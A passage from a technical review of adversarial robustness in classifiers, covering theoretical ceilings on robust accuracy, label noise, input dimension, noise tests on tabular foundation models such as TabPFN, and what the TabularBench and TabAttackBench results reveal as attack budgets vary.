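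Bhagoji and colleagues computed the matching limit for pairs of image classes, with 2,000 training images per class, and compared it with the performance of networks they had trained to resist attacks. The networks fell short of the limit, and the gap widened as the L2 budget grew. On the handwritten digits 3 and 7, training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8. Under L∞, the classes were so well separated that the limit was of little interest. Low robust accuracy on these images was due mostly to the models.

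*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) estimates that certified robust accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which a proof rules out every successful attack. The estimate is based on the Bayes error, the error that even the best classifier makes because the classes overlap. The best methods had reached 62.84% by 2023, so this limit would leave little room for improvement.

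Part of the difference may come from how each group represents the data. A matching limit computed from a sample covers only the rows in that sample. With few rows and many columns, rows tend to be far apart, so few pairs from different classes can be perturbed to the same point within the budget, and the task looks easier than it would with more data. This also applies to matching on real tables.

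### Several classes and other losses

Later researchers extended the matching limit to more than two classes, where it may be possible to perturb three or more rows to the same point. If this is possible for one row from each of three classes, the best accuracy on those rows is one third. Checking the rows only in pairs gives a looser but still valid limit of one half.

Those extensions counted only right and wrong predictions, but most neural networks train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives limits for cross-entropy, the quadratic loss and a family of losses between cross-entropy and error counting.

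Suppose an attacker can turn three repaid loans and one defaulted loan into the same row. A model that always predicts repayment for that row gets 75% right, which is the best possible accuracy. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives repayment a probability of 75%. The average loss is then 0.56, and no model can have a lower worst-case loss on those four loans. An engineer can therefore compare the loss during robust training with its limit. Both limits apply to every type of model, including decision trees, because they depend only on the data and the allowed changes.

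### Why random noise does so much less damage

On the table with 100 weak columns, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers it by almost 48. Both changes have an L2 length of about 2, but most of the random noise cancels in the weighted sum.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the earlier √d result from linear classifiers to curved decision boundaries, and to attackers who can search only a random subspace. Let r be the L2 distance from a row to the nearest point where the prediction changes. A change in a random direction must have length of order √d × r to alter the prediction. If the attacker can search for the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions, a length of about √(d/m) × r is enough. With 10,000 columns and a subspace of 100 dimensions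 (1% of the total), the attacker needs a change only about ten times as long as the unrestricted minimum.

The result requires the boundary to be smooth and nearly flat over the distances involved, and flatter still when m is a small share of d. For a single random direction, the factor is only a rough guide because the noise can happen to point almost parallel to the boundary. On four combinations of image network and dataset, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction, even when m was 1% of d. The theorem does not cover decision trees, whose boundaries are made of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners.

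Attackers of tabular models usually control particular columns rather than a random subspace. The formula still works if the weights are even, so an attacker who can edit 25 of the 100 weak columns needs an L2 change twice as long as one who can edit them all. If there is one strong column among 99 irrelevant ones, the result depends entirely on whether the attacker controls the strong one.

On the table with 100 weak columns, an L∞ attacker whose budget equals the standard deviation of the noise in each column moves the score ten times as far as the noise typically does. On the table with one strong column, the same attacker moves it only about as far as the noise does. A random-noise test can therefore be quite informative about adversarial robustness when a model relies on one or two columns, but almost worthless when it spreads its weight over hundreds.

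### Wrong labels in the training data

Feature noise makes the classes overlap. Label noise in the training data lowers robustness because the model learns from wrong labels, but it doesn't make the true classes any less separable.

Suppose the bank's file lists a repaid loan as a default, and the model fits its training data perfectly, so it predicts default for that row. Clean accuracy barely drops, because a new applicant will almost never match the row exactly. But an attacker with budget ε can change any row within ε of the mislabeled one to match it and get the wrong prediction.

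*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) turned this into the first theorem on the subject. The theorem assumes that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing a fair share of the rows and only one class. For example, suppose the rows are split evenly among ten such balls and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. With about 1,060 training rows, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains at least one wrong label. Any model that fits all the labels then has a robust accuracy of zero once the budget equals the width of a ball.

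Real data may not form such clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop the assumption and prove a similar result for any bounded data. If the training set is large enough, every model that fits the noisy labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of the distribution. The required number of rows is

(8N/η) × log(2N/δ),

where η is the share of wrong labels, δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and N is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the data.

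N can be very large in high dimensions. If values are spread evenly over d columns scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.2 gives N = 5^d. With 5% of labels wrong and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 5.9 million rows for five columns and more than 10²³ rows for 28 columns. Fewer rows are needed when the rows cluster or the columns mostly repeat one another.

Paleka and Sanyal also prove that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. They construct data on a high-dimensional sphere where a model can fit an exponentially large noisy training set and remain almost perfectly robust. The model predicts the correct label everywhere except in tiny regions around the mislabeled points, and in high dimensions these regions are too far from most other points for an attacker to reach.

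Wrong labels can make trained networks vulnerable with far less data than the theorem requires. On 50,000 images of handwritten digits, vulnerability rises clearly with the share of wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks tend to learn smooth functions, so fitting one wrong label bends the boundary over a much wider area. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of rows needed grows only polynomially with the number of columns. Decision trees could be similarly vulnerable, since a fully grown tree gives the wrong label to a whole box around the mislabelled row.

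The pattern of label errors affects robustness, as does their number. Paleka and Sanyal trained image networks on labels from human annotators and on labels with the same share of errors placed at random. On CIFAR-10, about 9% of the human labels were wrong. The random errors reduced robustness more, and the CIFAR-10 network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an attacker to exploit. A coding fault that flips labels throughout a loan file would resemble the random errors more closely.

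*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies regression using the weights with the smallest L2 norm that fit noisy training data exactly. Under the paper's conditions, as rows are added, the ordinary prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks to zero, but the error under any fixed L2 perturbation budget grows without bound. The same procedure gives a robust model when the data contain no noise.

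This seems to contradict Ribeiro and Schön, who found that such weights shrink as columns are added. The results differ because the variance of the columns differs. Ribeiro and Schön's columns are uncorrelated and vary equally, so a model can fit noise by giving each a little weight. Hao and Zhang's data include many directions with very little variance, and a model needs large weights there to fit the same noise. Near-duplicate columns create such directions because the difference between them barely varies. A model can give these columns large opposite weights, which an attacker can exploit by raising one column and lowering the other.

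However, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still come close to the best possible robust accuracy. Their result requires adversarial training (training on attacked rows) and a moderate perturbation budget.

Two surveys disagree about how much memorisation contributes to adversarial vulnerability. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that memorisation is not the source, but says that relevant studies are lacking. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that memorising wrong labels hurts robustness, while memorising unusual but correctly labelled examples has little effect. The theorems and experiments support the later survey on wrong labels, but they do not show that label noise is the main cause of vulnerability. Sanyal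 and colleagues found that removing label noise was not enough to make a network robust.

### What a low score can mean

Robust accuracy alone does not show whether a model is poor or whether no model could do better on the data. At an L∞ budget of 0.2, a robust accuracy of 50% is the best possible result on the table with 100 weak columns, but it is 46 points below what a good model could achieve on the table with one strong column.

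Many tables have both strong and weak columns. If the two invented tables are combined into one with 101 columns, the classifier with the best clean accuracy uses every column and gets 99.8% right. Under an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.2, its accuracy falls to 89.8%. A classifier that ignores the 100 weak columns has a clean accuracy of 97.7% and an accuracy under attack of 96.4%, the highest possible for this table. The first classifier's lower accuracy under attack comes from training for clean accuracy alone, and switching to the second would fix it but lower clean accuracy by about two points.

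The type of model can limit robustness. Fawzi and colleagues (2015) describe images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The two classes also differ very slightly in overall brightness. A linear classifier can label every image correctly, but only by using brightness, so a tiny change to an image can make it fail. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line and withstands much larger changes.

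A shortage of training rows can also lower the score. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the best result that any learning method can achieve from a given number of rows when it has to estimate the class means. For 100 columns with σ = 1 and means that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, their formula gives a best clean accuracy of about 92% with 25 training rows. The best robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.1 is about 77%. With unlimited rows, the figures are about 98% and 90%, so the shortage lowers robust accuracy by about twice as much as clean accuracy.

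A ceiling also helps check high scores. If an evaluator reported 70% robust accuracy on the table with 100 weak columns at an L∞ budget of 0.2, the attack must have missed many adversarial examples, because no model can exceed 50% there by more than sampling error.

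## Experiments that vary dimension or noise and hold the rest fixed

Real tables usually differ in number of features, noise and subject all at once, so comparing their robustness scores doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Some researchers therefore build datasets that vary one property and hold the others fixed. The experiments that include an attack have mostly used images, and most of those on tables have added random noise instead.

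### A label that depends on one column or on all of them

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares two tasks on the same kind of row. Each row has d independent columns with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (the uniform cube). The label is 1 in the first task if the first column is above 0.5, and in the second if the columns add up to more than d/2. A model that applies the correct rule makes no errors on unaltered rows in either task.

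An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can flip the one-column label only when that column lies within ε of 0.5. The robust error, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy, is therefore 2ε. At a budget of 0.05 it is 10%, however many columns the row has. When the label depends on the sum, the attacker moves every column in the same direction and shifts the sum by dε. The natural spread of the sum grows only as √d, so in a wide table almost every row is within reach of the boundary. Ding and colleagues prove that

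robust error ≥ 1 − 1/(4dε²).

With 756 columns and a budget of 0.05, 4dε² is 7.56, so the robust error is at least 86.8%. With 100 columns or fewer at the same budget, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it is uninformative.

The proof uses each row's L2 distance from the boundary, where the columns add up to d/2. This distance is |sum − d/2|/√d, and its mean square equals the variance of a single column. The attacker can move a row up to ε√d towards the boundary, so by Markov's inequality the share of rows out of reach is at most the variance divided by dε². Ding and colleagues use a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a column between 0 and 1. A uniformly distributed column has a variance of only 1/12, which raises the guaranteed error for 756 columns to 95.6%. If the sum is treated as normally distributed, the attacker can flip an estimated 64% of rows with 28 columns and practically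 all of them with 756.

These figures apply to a model that follows the true rule. With 756 columns, a model that always predicts the same label would have a much higher robust accuracy, 50%.

Ding and colleagues also show that on the uniform cube with ten equally common classes, an L2 budget of 0.5 defeats any perfectly accurate classifier on at least 94% of rows, regardless of the number of columns. Simonetto and colleagues use the same budget on their tables, but real data need not behave like the cube. Ding and colleagues give a counterexample using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network that provably misclassifies at most 3% of the test images under an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3. With the original grey values, the same training method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.7%.

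In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether photographs meet the assumptions behind such theorems. They used a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which guarantees that the attacker succeeds on at least a share

1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

of a class, counting images that the model already gets wrong. U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images of a class fit into a box of volume e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values, then U is at least e^(λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. At realistic budgets, values this large push the guaranteed share below zero, so the theorem predicts nothing about these images.

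The estimates of λ are rough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues got at least 30,000 seed images per class by making altered copies of 300 originals, so the boxes may be smaller than the true classes. The uniform-cube figures are better read as an illustration than as a forecast for tables with yes/no columns and skewed amounts, because such data are far from evenly spread.

### Same labels, different pixel values

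Ding and colleagues then altered real images without changing what they show. They trained and attacked new networks on each version. The number of pixels, the classes and the L∞ budget stayed the same across versions of each dataset. On MNIST, they smoothed the edges of the digits or rounded the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1 or pulled them towards the middle. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

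| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Digits, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Digits, strongest smoothing | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| Photographs, values pulled to the middle | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| Photographs, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
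| Photographs, values pushed towards 0 and 1 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

With ordinary training, clean accuracy varied by at most about two points, while robust accuracy varied by 15 points on the digits and 46 on the photographs. The robust accuracy figures come from a gradient attack with 40 steps on digits and 10 on photographs, so a stronger attack might lower them. But the guarantees for the rounded and original digits differ in the same direction as the attack results.

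A harder task can have higher robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced photographs of clothing to their outlines, clean accuracy under ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

They tested two explanations, and neither was enough. The first was that pixels close to 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, because values cannot leave that range. Letting the attack leave the range hardly changed robust accuracy on the photographs. The second was the distance between classes, which grows when values move towards 0 and 1. They shrank the original and rounded digits towards mid-grey until the distances matched those of moderately smoothed digits, but robust accuracy was still 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the rounded ones.

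Part of the effect on photographs resembles the rescaling problem in tabular data. The transformation in the last row of the table moves pixel values of 0.45 and 0.55 to about 0.125 and 0.875. A budget of 0.03 is 30% of the original gap between them but about 4% of the new one.

A bank faces a similar choice when it decides whether to take the logarithm of income. If it rescales incomes of $10,000 to $130,000 linearly to 0–1, an L∞ budget of 0.05 lets every applicant add $6,000. If it takes logarithms first, the same budget lets each applicant add about 14%, which is $2,700 on an income of $20,000 and $13,700 on one of $100,000. Taking logarithms loses no information, so the best possible clean accuracy stays the same, but robust accuracy can change.

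### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the number of pixels in three image datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the network had to trace to one of ten generators. They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, keeping the labels and the split between training and test images the same. For each dataset and size, they trained four types of network, each without a defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

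Their attack follows the gradient and stops as soon as the prediction changes. They report the distortion needed for a 90% attack success rate, which is the mean squared change per input value needed to flip 90% of the correctly classified images. A lower figure means the network is easier to attack.

From the smallest size to the largest, this distortion for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on the food images and more than 20 on the generated images. On food, the most robust network was always an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image network. The last two columns below convert its results to a typical change per value and a total L2 change.

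| Pixels per side | Input values | Mean squared change for 90% success | Typical change per value | Total L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 0.018 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 0.012 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 0.009 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 0.008 | 5.22 |

The change per value falls by more than half, but the total L2 change more than doubles. With a fixed L2 budget of 3, an attacker would flip the model's predictions on at least 90% of the images at the two smaller sizes and fewer than 90% at the two larger ones. An evaluator using that budget could conclude that larger images are safer, so the finding that larger images are easier to attack depends on measuring distortion per pixel.

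The √d rule for untrained networks predicts that the change per value falls by a factor of 6.25 over this range. For the network in the table, it fell by a factor of 2.4. On food images, it fell by a factor of between 2.6 and 5.3 for the four undefended networks. Vulnerability per pixel therefore grew, but more slowly than the rule predicts.

On the generated images, the two measures sometimes agree. For an undefended ResNet-50, the total L2 change fell from 0.29 to 0.16 as image size increased, so larger images were easier to attack by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a task depends on weak cues. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, which may contain the generator's traces, so the experiment changed the available information as well as the number of inputs.

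One of the four network types uses CLIP, a pretrained image model, and resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so its number of inputs stays fixed. The mean squared distortion per value needed to fool it on food images still fell by a factor of 6.5. The number of inputs therefore cannot explain the whole trend.

These results come from images, so applying them to tables is an inference. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so enlarging a photograph adds mostly near-copies of existing inputs. The closest equivalent in a loan table would be replacing yearly income with twelve monthly incomes. Adding unrelated columns is a different kind of change. An attacker editing a loan table also has to keep the instalment consistent with the interest rate, a constraint that doesn't arise when editing pixels.

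### Useless columns and wrong labels in a table

In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) ran controlled tests, without an attacker, on version 2 of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN is pretrained on a large collection of synthetic tables and predicts new rows from labelled example rows in its input, with no further training.

Hu and Ghelichi generated tables with two classes and two informative columns, then added one difficulty at a time. In the tests with extra columns, TabPFN received 1,500 example rows. The correlated columns were squares, products, sines and exponentials of the informative ones. In the tests with wrong labels, the tables had 6,000 example rows and 16 columns.

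They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They repeated the tests on several kinds of generated data, two of which appear below.

| What they varied | Range | ROC-AUC, well-separated classes | ROC-AUC, classes closer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total columns, by adding random ones | 8 to 512 | 0.995 to 0.997 | 0.888 to 0.875 |
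| Correlated columns in a table of 512 | 2 to 128 | 0.997 to 0.997 | 0.875 to 0.873 |
| Share of wrong labels | 5% to 35% | 0.999 to 0.999 | 0.931 to 0.924 |

TabPFN's ranking of rows was very stable, but the tests are too coarse to detect small effects. When Hu and Ghelichi varied the number of example rows in the setting with the closer classes, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.873 to 0.995 with no trend. Chance differences between generated tables were therefore larger than any change in the table above.

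ROC-AUC is also fairly insensitive to random errors in the training labels. If a fixed share of labels is wrong at random in both classes, the probabilities a model learns move towards 0.5, but their order can stay the same. The test labels must have been correct, because with 35% of them wrong even a perfect ranking would score only 0.65.

Hu and Ghelichi also recorded attention, the weight the model gives each column when it combines information. In the tests with well-separated classes, an informative column received on average 48 times as much attention as a random one when there were 8 columns, and 168 times as much when there were 512. They take this as evidence that TabPFN concentrates on useful columns. But the larger table had 510 random columns, which together received about 60% of the attention across columns, compared with 6% in the smaller table.

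Attention does not measure how strongly a column affects the prediction, so this does not prove that the random columns made the model easier to attack. It does show why stable rankings are weak evidence that they didn't. In the earlier linear example, adding 700 irrelevant columns with tiny weights more than quadrupled how far an L∞ attacker could move the model's output, and ROC-AUC on unaltered rows would barely reflect this.

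### Random rows and distorted columns

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 49 classification datasets, most of them real. They tested three tabular foundation models (TabPFN version 2, TabICLv2 and Mitra) and trained XGBoost on the same altered data.

Their "noise padding" adds random rows to the labelled examples, drawing each value from the distribution of its own column. The number of columns stays the same. In two other tests, hub poisoning flips the labels of examples that lie closest to their neighbours, and boundary poisoning flips the labels of those near the border between classes.

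The remaining tests in the table below distort the columns. One takes the cube root of every value, and another replaces each value with its rank in the column. "SVD burial" ranks directions in the data by how much the rows vary along them, then shrinks the top quarter by a factor of ten and magnifies the rest by ten.

| Change to the data | TabPFN accuracy | Change, points | XGBoost accuracy | Change, points |
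|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | | 82.8% | |
| Noise padding | 84.5% | −0.9 | 82.1% | −0.7 |
| Hub poisoning | 82.8% | −2.6 | 78.2% | −4.6 |
| Boundary poisoning | 84.3% | −1.1 | 81.9% | −0.9 |
| Cube root | 84.8% | −0.6 | 82.8% | 0.0 |
| Ranks | 75.6% | −9.8 | 73.7% | −9.1 |
| SVD burial | 79.6% | −5.8 | 75.8% | −7.0 |

Random rows did little damage to either model. On a subset of 24 datasets, noise padding lowered TabICLv2's score by 0.6 points and Mitra's by 0.5, compared with 2.7 for a small neural network trained from scratch.

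The loss from converting values to ranks is harder to interpret. Biloš and colleagues attribute it to the way TabPFN and TabICLv2 compare distances between rows, and note that the small neural network lost only about half as much. But XGBoost lost almost as much as TabPFN on the 49 datasets, although decision trees use only the order of the values in a column. Taking cube roots also preserves the order, and XGBoost lost nothing from it. The ranking step must therefore have changed something besides distances, perhaps how the ranks of the test rows lined up with those of the examples. Mitra, which converts columns to quantiles itself, lost only 0.4 points on the 24 datasets.

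Biloš and colleagues also compared TabPFN with ridge, a linear method, on five tests. TabPFN lost 1.8 to 8.4 points, and ridge lost 0 to 4.3. In one test, ridge lost nothing by design because the attack moved the example rows only in directions that ridge ignores. TabPFN lost 4.7 points to that attack, which searched for 200 steps within an L2 budget of 1.

That test comes closest to an adversarial attack as defined here, but, like the label-flipping tests, it alters the training examples rather than the row being classified.

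A model can be stable under random noise or padding and still be vulnerable to attack, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, while an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. TabPFN's loss of 0.9 points under noise padding is therefore very weak evidence of how it would perform under attack.

Both groups also tested an older version of the model. Xiaomi (2026) rates TabPFN version 2 at 1,184 and TabPFN-3 at 1,800, based on head-to-head comparisons on 13 regression datasets. The noise results may not hold for the newer models.

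### Attacking tables of different widths

Scholten (2026), in the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, attacked TabPFN on tables of different widths at a range of L∞ budgets. A binary search estimated the smallest budget that changes the model's prediction for each test row. Vulnerability increased with the number of columns.

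This matches the direction expected from the arithmetic for L∞ budgets when a model gives weight to many columns. The result does not show that wider tables would also be more vulnerable under a fixed L2 budget. The smallest budgets found may also be higher than the true minimum, because Scholten relied on attacks.

None of these studies varies dimension, noise and budget together on tabular data, though the three can interact strongly, as they do in the two-class model with Gaussian noise. On the table with 100 weak columns, the best possible robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.1 is 84.1%. Adding 300 more columns of the same kind raises it to 97.7%, and doubling the noise brings it back to 84.1%. At a budget of 0.2, it is 50% in all three cases. The same experiment could therefore show a considerable benefit from extra columns or none, depending on which of the two budgets it used.

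## What benchmarks on real tables show when the budget varies

Benchmarks on real tables can show how models' scores and rankings change on the same table as the budget grows. Most of the evidence comes from two 2024 papers by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* introduced an attack that respects domain constraints, and *TabularBench* used it to test more than 200 models. Later researchers reused the datasets, the attack and some of the trained models.

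### One attack, one budget and five tables

| Data | Rows | Features | Rules linking features | Class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | Loans to refuse |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | Patients who die |
| Botnet | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | Botnet traffic |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | Malicious programs |

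The attack has two stages. The first follows the gradient for ten steps. Each step changes the row to increase the model's error minus a penalty for every broken rule, then recalculates any column that a rule derives from other columns. This stage runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, and halves its step size when progress stalls.

Rows that survive the first stage go to the second, a genetic search. In each of 100 rounds, the search creates 100 candidate rows. It favours candidates that lower the model's confidence in the right answer, stay close to the original row and satisfy the rules. The attack succeeds only if the final row is valid, lies within the budget and gets a wrong prediction.

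The standard budget is an L2 distance of 0.5 on every table. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* does not state how it scales the columns when measuring this distance, so readers cannot convert the budget into dollars or accounts from the paper alone. All scores are accuracies on the attacked class.

### Where the ranking changes

Simonetto and colleagues also repeated the attack at budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5. They tested five types of neural network. STG learns which columns to switch off, and RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, which removes most of its connections. VIME first trains without labels. TabNet and TabTransformer use attention to set how much each column counts. The table gives their accuracy on phishing addresses.

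| Model | No attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 93.3% | 81.4% | 58.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 69.7% | 49.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 36.5% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 31.5% | 8.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The five models are within two points of each other without an attack, but almost 60 points apart at a budget of 0.25. STG leads clearly at 0.25 and 0.5, ties with VIME at 1 and shares last place at 5.

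The reversal at 5 means little, because the best score at that budget is only 2.3%. A reversal at smaller budgets is more informative. TabTransformer is almost ten points ahead of TabNet at 0.25 but two points behind at 0.5, so an evaluator who tested only one of these budgets would get a different ranking depending on which one they chose.

The next table gives the highest-scoring model on each of the four datasets in the sweep.

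| Data | No attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabTransformer, 69.5% | STG, 59.5% | STG, 53.6% | STG, 38.5% | STG, 48.9% |
| Phishing | RLN, 94.4% | STG, 81.4% | STG, 58.0% | STG, 16.1% | RLN, 2.3% |
| Intensive care | TabNet, 79.7% | STG, 70.3% | STG, 63.8% | STG, 50.2% | VIME, 8.4% |
| Botnet | RLN, 97.8% | STG and TabTransformer, 95.3% | STG and TabTransformer, 95.3% | STG, 95.3% | STG, 95.3% |

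STG never has the highest clean accuracy, but it has the highest or joint-highest robust accuracy on every table at the three budgets from 0.25 to 1. The choice of model therefore depends more on whether there is an attacker than on which of these budgets is used. On the intensive-care data, TabNet has the highest clean accuracy but the lowest robust accuracy at all three budgets.

The rankings below first place are less stable. On the same data, TabTransformer and VIME are half a point apart at a budget of 0.25, but VIME leads by more than four points at 0.5. RLN is second at budgets up to 1 and last at 5. One summary table in *TabularBench* lists STG's score at 0.5 as 50.3%, which would move it out of first place, but the detailed results there and the earlier paper both give 63.8%.

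STG may lead because it switches off columns that an attacker could use. Relying on few columns is not enough alone to make a model robust, since RLN also produces very sparse networks and its accuracy on loans was already 0% at a budget of 0.25.

On the botnet data, the budget hardly affects most of the scores. TabNet scores 0% at all four budgets, so its accuracy must fall to zero below 0.25, where the sweep has no measurements. STG stays at 95.3% when the budget grows twentyfold. RLN's score is also flat, at 94.0% from 0.5 upwards, but a longer search at 0.5 reduced it to zero. A flat curve can therefore mean that the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

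### Defended models and false alarms

The budget also affects which defence looks better. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with synthetic rows from several data generators. On the phishing data at a budget of 0.5, TabNet with adversarial training alone scored 91.8%, and the best version that also used synthetic rows scored 89.9%. At a budget of 5, adversarial training alone fell to 0%, while the version with synthetic rows stayed above 40%.

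The 91.8% score leaves out the adversarially trained TabNet's errors on legitimate addresses. Before any attack, the model caught 99.4% of the phishing addresses but classified only 70.0% of all addresses correctly. Half the addresses are legitimate, so it must have flagged about 59% of those as phishing. The same calculation gives less than 5% for TabNet with ordinary training.

*TabularBench* also includes models that score well by flagging everything. In its detailed results at a budget of 0.5, 17 models have a robust accuracy of 100.0%, and all of them put every row, or nearly every row, in the attacked class. On the botnet data, some of them have an overall accuracy of 0.7%, which is the share of botnet traffic in the table.

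Simonetto and colleagues leave such collapsed models out of their main figures, but their online leaderboard was less strict in 2024. Its top-ranked STG model for botnet traffic had a robust accuracy of 98.3%, yet only about 1.3% of the traffic it flagged came from botnets. A high, flat robustness curve is therefore informative only alongside the false-alarm rate.

### Why the malware models look robust

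The malware dataset is by far the widest of the five, and the attack barely affects its models. At a budget of 0.5, TabNet with ordinary training falls from 99% to 97%, TabTransformer and RLN each fall from 95% to 94%, and VIME and STG stay at 95% and 93%. Simonetto and colleagues call the malware models completely robust and exclude the dataset from their study of improved defences, so their conclusions about those defences come from tables with at most 756 features.

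One possible explanation is that the budget is too small to change most of the features. *TabularBench* lists four kinds of malware feature:

- the code libraries that a program imports
- the individual functions that it imports
- the sections of the program file
- statistics such as the share of the file made up by each possible byte value

It does not give the data types or the scaling. The feature descriptions suggest that imports are yes/no features, because a program either imports a library or does not. If so, the budget of 0.5 rules out every change to the imports, because it is too small to flip a yes/no feature on either 0–1 or standardised columns.

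The byte statistics do not fit this explanation. The shares of the 256 possible byte values can change by tiny amounts. If the model receives these shares unscaled, a budget of 0.5 allows a very large change, since an attacker can convert about 35% of a file from one byte value to another (√(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.5). If the budget does prevent changes to the imports, then either the models rely very little on the byte statistics, the rules prevent such large changes, or the attack missed them.

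The phishing data give partial evidence that discrete features alone do not protect a model when some of them can change in small enough steps. The dataset's rules refer to features such as the length of an address and the number of slashes, which take only whole values, yet every model tested on it loses accuracy at a budget of 0.25.

*TabularBench* points to the number of features and the breadth of the rules, which would make the search the obstacle, while the frozen-import explanation points to the budget. If the search is the obstacle, more search rounds at a budget of 0.5 should lower robust accuracy, whereas if the budget is the obstacle, robust accuracy should start to fall once the budget is large enough to flip an import. *TabularBench* varies the budget only for models with adversarial training, so its results cannot show which explanation holds for undefended models.

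The models may also actually be robust to L2 changes. Ribeiro and Schön showed that when a table has more columns than rows, as this one does, adding columns can reduce the L2 length of a linear model's weights. Their result covers linear regression with uncorrelated columns, so it is only suggestive for neural networks trained on malware. Until someone separates these explanations, the malware scores are weak evidence that wide tables are hard to attack.

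### How attacks spread their changes

*TabAttackBench*, the 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, covers smaller tables and a finer range of budgets. Its eleven datasets have between 5 and 105 columns after encoding. Eight contain only numerical features, and three also contain categorical ones. The four models are logistic regression, a small neural network, and two attention-based networks (TabTransformer and FT-Transformer). The budgets are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, on columns rescaled to 0–1.

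Three of the five attacks work within an L∞ budget. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the gradient, BIM takes ten smaller steps, and PGD does the same as BIM from a random starting point. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for a small L2 change. None of the five enforces rules between columns.

Attack success rises with the budget differently across models and tables. On Adult, a table of census records, attacks needed larger budgets to succeed as often against the two attention-based models as against the other two. On the jm1 table, the success rate jumped from its starting level to almost 100% between neighbouring budgets for several attacks and models. In such a case, a benchmark with a single budget could show either near-complete robustness or near-complete failure, depending on the budget chosen.

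The published formula for the attack success rate counts every row with a wrong prediction, including rows the model already misclassified. Logistic regression has a clean accuracy of 63.7% on the Higgs dataset, so its success rate under this formula is 36.3% before the attack changes any rows.

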